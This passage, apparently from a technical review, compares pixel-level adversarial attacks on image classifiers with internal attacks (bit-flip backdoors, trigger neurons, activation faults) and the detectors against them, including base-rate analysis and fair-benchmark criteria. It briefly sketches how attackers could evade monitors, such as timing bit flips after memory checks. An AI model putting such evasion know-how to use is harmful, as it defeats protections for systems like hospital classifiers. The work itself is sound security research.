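| One or a few pixels | One picture | The input picture | Yes | No | No | Filter the picture and classify it again |
| One activation | One picture | The running software or the chip | No | No | Only if it happens during the test | Compute the layer twice |
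| One activation, in a network trained to react to it | The backdoor stays; each fault lasts one picture | The training process and the chip | No | Yes, but there may be no clean version to compare | No | Compute the layer twice |
| One neuron that reacts to a trigger | Until someone replaces the model | Write access to the model | Yes, in trigger pictures | Yes; an added neuron also changes the code | No | Compare the model with a trusted copy |
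| One bit that makes a trigger work | Until someone reloads the model | A program on the same machine | Yes, in trigger pictures | Yes, in memory but not in the file | Rarely, unless other bits flip too | Check the weights in memory |
| A few sign bits that ruin accuracy | Until someone reloads the model | A way to flip bits in memory | No | Yes, in memory but not in the file | Yes | Run a few labelled pictures |

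Several internal attacks leave traces in both the model and the picture, because they also need an altered picture. OneFlip needs a flipped bit and a trigger, and LoneNeuron needs an extra unit and a watermark. *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) describes a backdoor triggered by a single pixel, which leaves the same kind of trace in the picture as an ordinary one-pixel attack.

A trigger in the input pictures gives the defender a second trace to look for, though it may be hard to detect. LoneNeuron's watermark, for example, was nearly invisible to people. The two traces may also be available at different times. Reloading a model after a bit flip removes the altered weight, so any saved trigger pictures may be the only evidence left.

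An attacker can also leave fainter traces in both the picture and the network by altering the two together. In *A Tale of Evil Twins*, Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019) compared this approach with altering only the picture or only the network to make the network mislabel a chosen picture. In one test on photographs of skin lesions, the network's confidence in the wrong label was about 25% when the picture was changed by 20% of what a picture-only attack would need. It was about 40% when the network was changed with 20% of the usual side effects, and above 80% when both changes were combined.

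The detection test required at least 75% confidence in the wrong label and used one detector for unusual networks and two for unusual pictures. The table shows the detection rates on a 20-class subset of ImageNet, with the picture change again given as a share of what a picture-only attack would need.

| Picture change | Network detector | First picture detector | Second picture detector |
|---|---|---|---|
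| 0 (only the network altered) | 63% | 17% | 16% |
| 0.35 (both altered) | 44% | 53% | 47% |

As the attacker relied more on changing the picture, those changes became easier to detect, while changes to the network became harder to detect. The picture is unaltered in the first row, so the 16% and 17% detection rates there may be mostly false alarms. The table doesn't show whether changes to networks or pictures are easier to detect in general, because each detector has its own threshold. On CIFAR-10, one mixed attack kept all three detection rates between 29% and 43%.

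The experiment also shows that an internal attack can work without altering the picture. When Pang and colleagues changed only the network, it mislabelled the original picture, and its accuracy on other CIFAR-10 pictures fell by 0.11%. Neither inspecting that picture nor running an ordinary accuracy test would reliably reveal such an attack.

### Whether internal changes are harder or easier to detect

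Internal attacks are often said to be harder to detect because the picture looks normal, but this assumes a defender who sees only pictures, such as a pathologist or a program that filters uploads. Such a defender can't see a changed activation or weight, but might notice a bright yellow pixel. The claim is weaker for backdoors that need a trigger, since a conspicuous trigger can be easier to spot than a faint change to the whole picture.

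Internal changes can be easier to detect than pixel changes because the defender can compare the weights with a trusted copy. This works only if the copy dates from before the attack, the defender can read the weights in working memory, and the attacker can't alter the checking program. A company that trains and runs its own classifier can meet these conditions. It can then find a single flipped bit more easily than a changed pixel that matches its surroundings, because a new picture usually has no earlier version to compare it with.

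If a hospital downloads a backdoored model from a dishonest supplier, comparing the running model with the downloaded copy will show no difference, because both contain the backdoor. The comparison also misses changes to activations, because they don't alter the weights. *BARE-AI* describes error-correcting memory as ineffective against targeted bit flips, so it is no substitute for a trusted copy.

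Without a clean copy, the hospital can still look for the trigger. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) describes a detector that, for each pair of classes, estimates the smallest change that can move a group of pictures from one class to the other. If one pair needs a much smaller change than the rest, the network may have a backdoor. In an example from *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019), this kind of search estimated a four-pixel trigger. But the method needs a trigger that works on many pictures, so it could miss a neuron that reacts to only one picture.

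Someone who uses a classifier over the internet can't read its weights, but *TamperNN* (2019) describes a way to check whether they have changed. Before deploying the model, its owner finds pictures whose labels change when all the weights move by small random amounts. Later, the owner submits these pictures to the running model and checks whether the labels are still the same.

A test on marker pictures is more sensitive than an ordinary accuracy test because the marker pictures are chosen to lie close to a class boundary. In the OneFlip example, the flipped bit added 0.075 to one class score on an ordinary picture. The same increase would change the label of a marker picture on which that class trailed by 0.05. The test would still miss a stealth neuron that outputs exactly zero on the marker pictures.

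The claim about trusted copies also depends on how pictures reach the classifier. If a camera signed each picture with a secret key, a defender could detect any later pixel change by checking the signature. A pixel change would then be as easy to detect as a changed model file. The signature would not help if the attacker altered the object in front of the camera or controlled the camera before it signed the picture.

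### When attacks are rare

A detector that checks pictures one by one has to make a decision about every picture, and nearly all of them may be clean. Suppose one picture in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. In a million pictures:

- 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them.
- 999,900 are clean, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

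Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about one in 100. The general formula is

share of real alarms = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)),

where d is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate and p is the share of pictures that are attacks. Raising d to 100% would add only one real alarm. To make half the alarms real, f would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one clean picture in 10,000.

A false alarm rate this low is hard to measure. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 pictures, so a detector that met this target would raise about one false alarm on the whole set. Most published detectors are far from a 99% detection rate at 1% false alarms. At the rates Sateesan and Dushku measured for PGD pictures, only about one alarm in 640 would be real.

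A second check can reduce false alarms. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a monitor that needs little compute, then running their slower detector only on the pictures the monitor flags. If two detectors each had the rates in the example and made mistakes independently, about 98 attacks and 100 clean pictures would set off both, so about half the alarms would be real. In practice, the same odd highlight or speck of dust may fool both detectors, which would leave more false alarms. Testing pictures in batches doesn't solve the problem either, because USAD lost most of its power when nearly all the pictures in a batch were clean.

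A single comparison with a trusted copy checks all of a model's weights, and intact weights match the copy exactly. If one model in 10,000 had an altered weight, comparing all 10,000 would give one alarm, and it would be real. False alarms would come mainly from practical mistakes, such as comparing with an outdated version after a legitimate update.

The advantage comes from having an exact reference. A statistical detector that inspects weights without one would again raise mostly false alarms. At the rates in the example, only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

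A single comparison also can't detect a bit that flips an hour later. An owner who repeats the comparison every ten minutes makes 144 a day, still far fewer than the million decisions a picture detector might have to make. Repeating an exact comparison doesn't add false alarms.

However, a real change isn't always harmful. In Sateesan and Dushku's tests, eight of the 18 networks with flipped 32-bit weights lost almost no accuracy. An exact comparison would flag all 18, while their monitor mostly ignored the harmless ones. They argue that this matters for satellites and remote sensors, where stopping the system to restore the weights can be expensive. But a monitor that ignores harmless changes may also miss a backdoor that hasn't been triggered yet.

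### What a fair comparison would require

A fair test would apply every attack to the same trained network. Hommes and colleagues came close with their pixel and activation triggers, but they used a separate network for each trigger, so their results could reflect the networks as well as the triggers.

A fair comparison would also need attacks that have the same effect. The harmful bit flips that Sateesan and Dushku tested made most of the network's answers wrong, while each adversarial picture caused one error. It would be better to compare a pixel attack with a bit-flip backdoor that gives the same pictures the same wrong label with the same confidence. Pang and colleagues held the confidence constant in this way.

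The comparison also has to use the same definition of success for every attack. *One Pixel is All I Need* points out that the original one-pixel study could count any wrong label as a success, whereas a backdoor has to produce the label the attacker chose. Vargas and Su counted only pictures that the network had classified correctly before the attack, and that rule would be sensible for every attack in the test.

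Each detector's threshold should give the same false alarm rate on the same clean pictures. For a check on the whole model, the researchers would also have to state how often it runs, because a 1% false alarm rate per picture and a 1% rate per model check can produce very different numbers of false alarms.

Tests should give all defenders the same access to the network or report results separately for each level of access. In *A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2023) detect attacks from small voltage changes on the chip that runs the network. They report 94.0% accuracy across several types of attack, including adversarial pictures and backdoors. Some of the methods they compare it with need the network's parameters or internal outputs, so they call the comparison "not quite fair" to their detector. But their detector also has an advantage, because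 they trained it on examples of the attacks.

Finally, both attackers should know the detector and have the same time and computing power to evade it. Sateesan and Dushku left such attacks out of their test. A pixel attacker could search for changes that keep the monitor's eight numbers within range. A bit-flip attacker could choose a weight with little effect on ordinary pictures, or flip a bit just after a memory check. USAD's results show that a detector's ranking can change once attackers adapt.

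Even then, a detection rate per picture would be hard to compare with one per model. Both kinds of detection could instead be measured by the number of wrong labels an attacker obtains before the first alarm. If a detector has an independent 16.1% chance of catching each attacked picture, the first alarm comes on average at about the sixth. With a memory check every ten minutes, the number depends on how many trigger pictures the attacker can submit before the next check. An attacker who needs only one wrong label may succeed in both cases.
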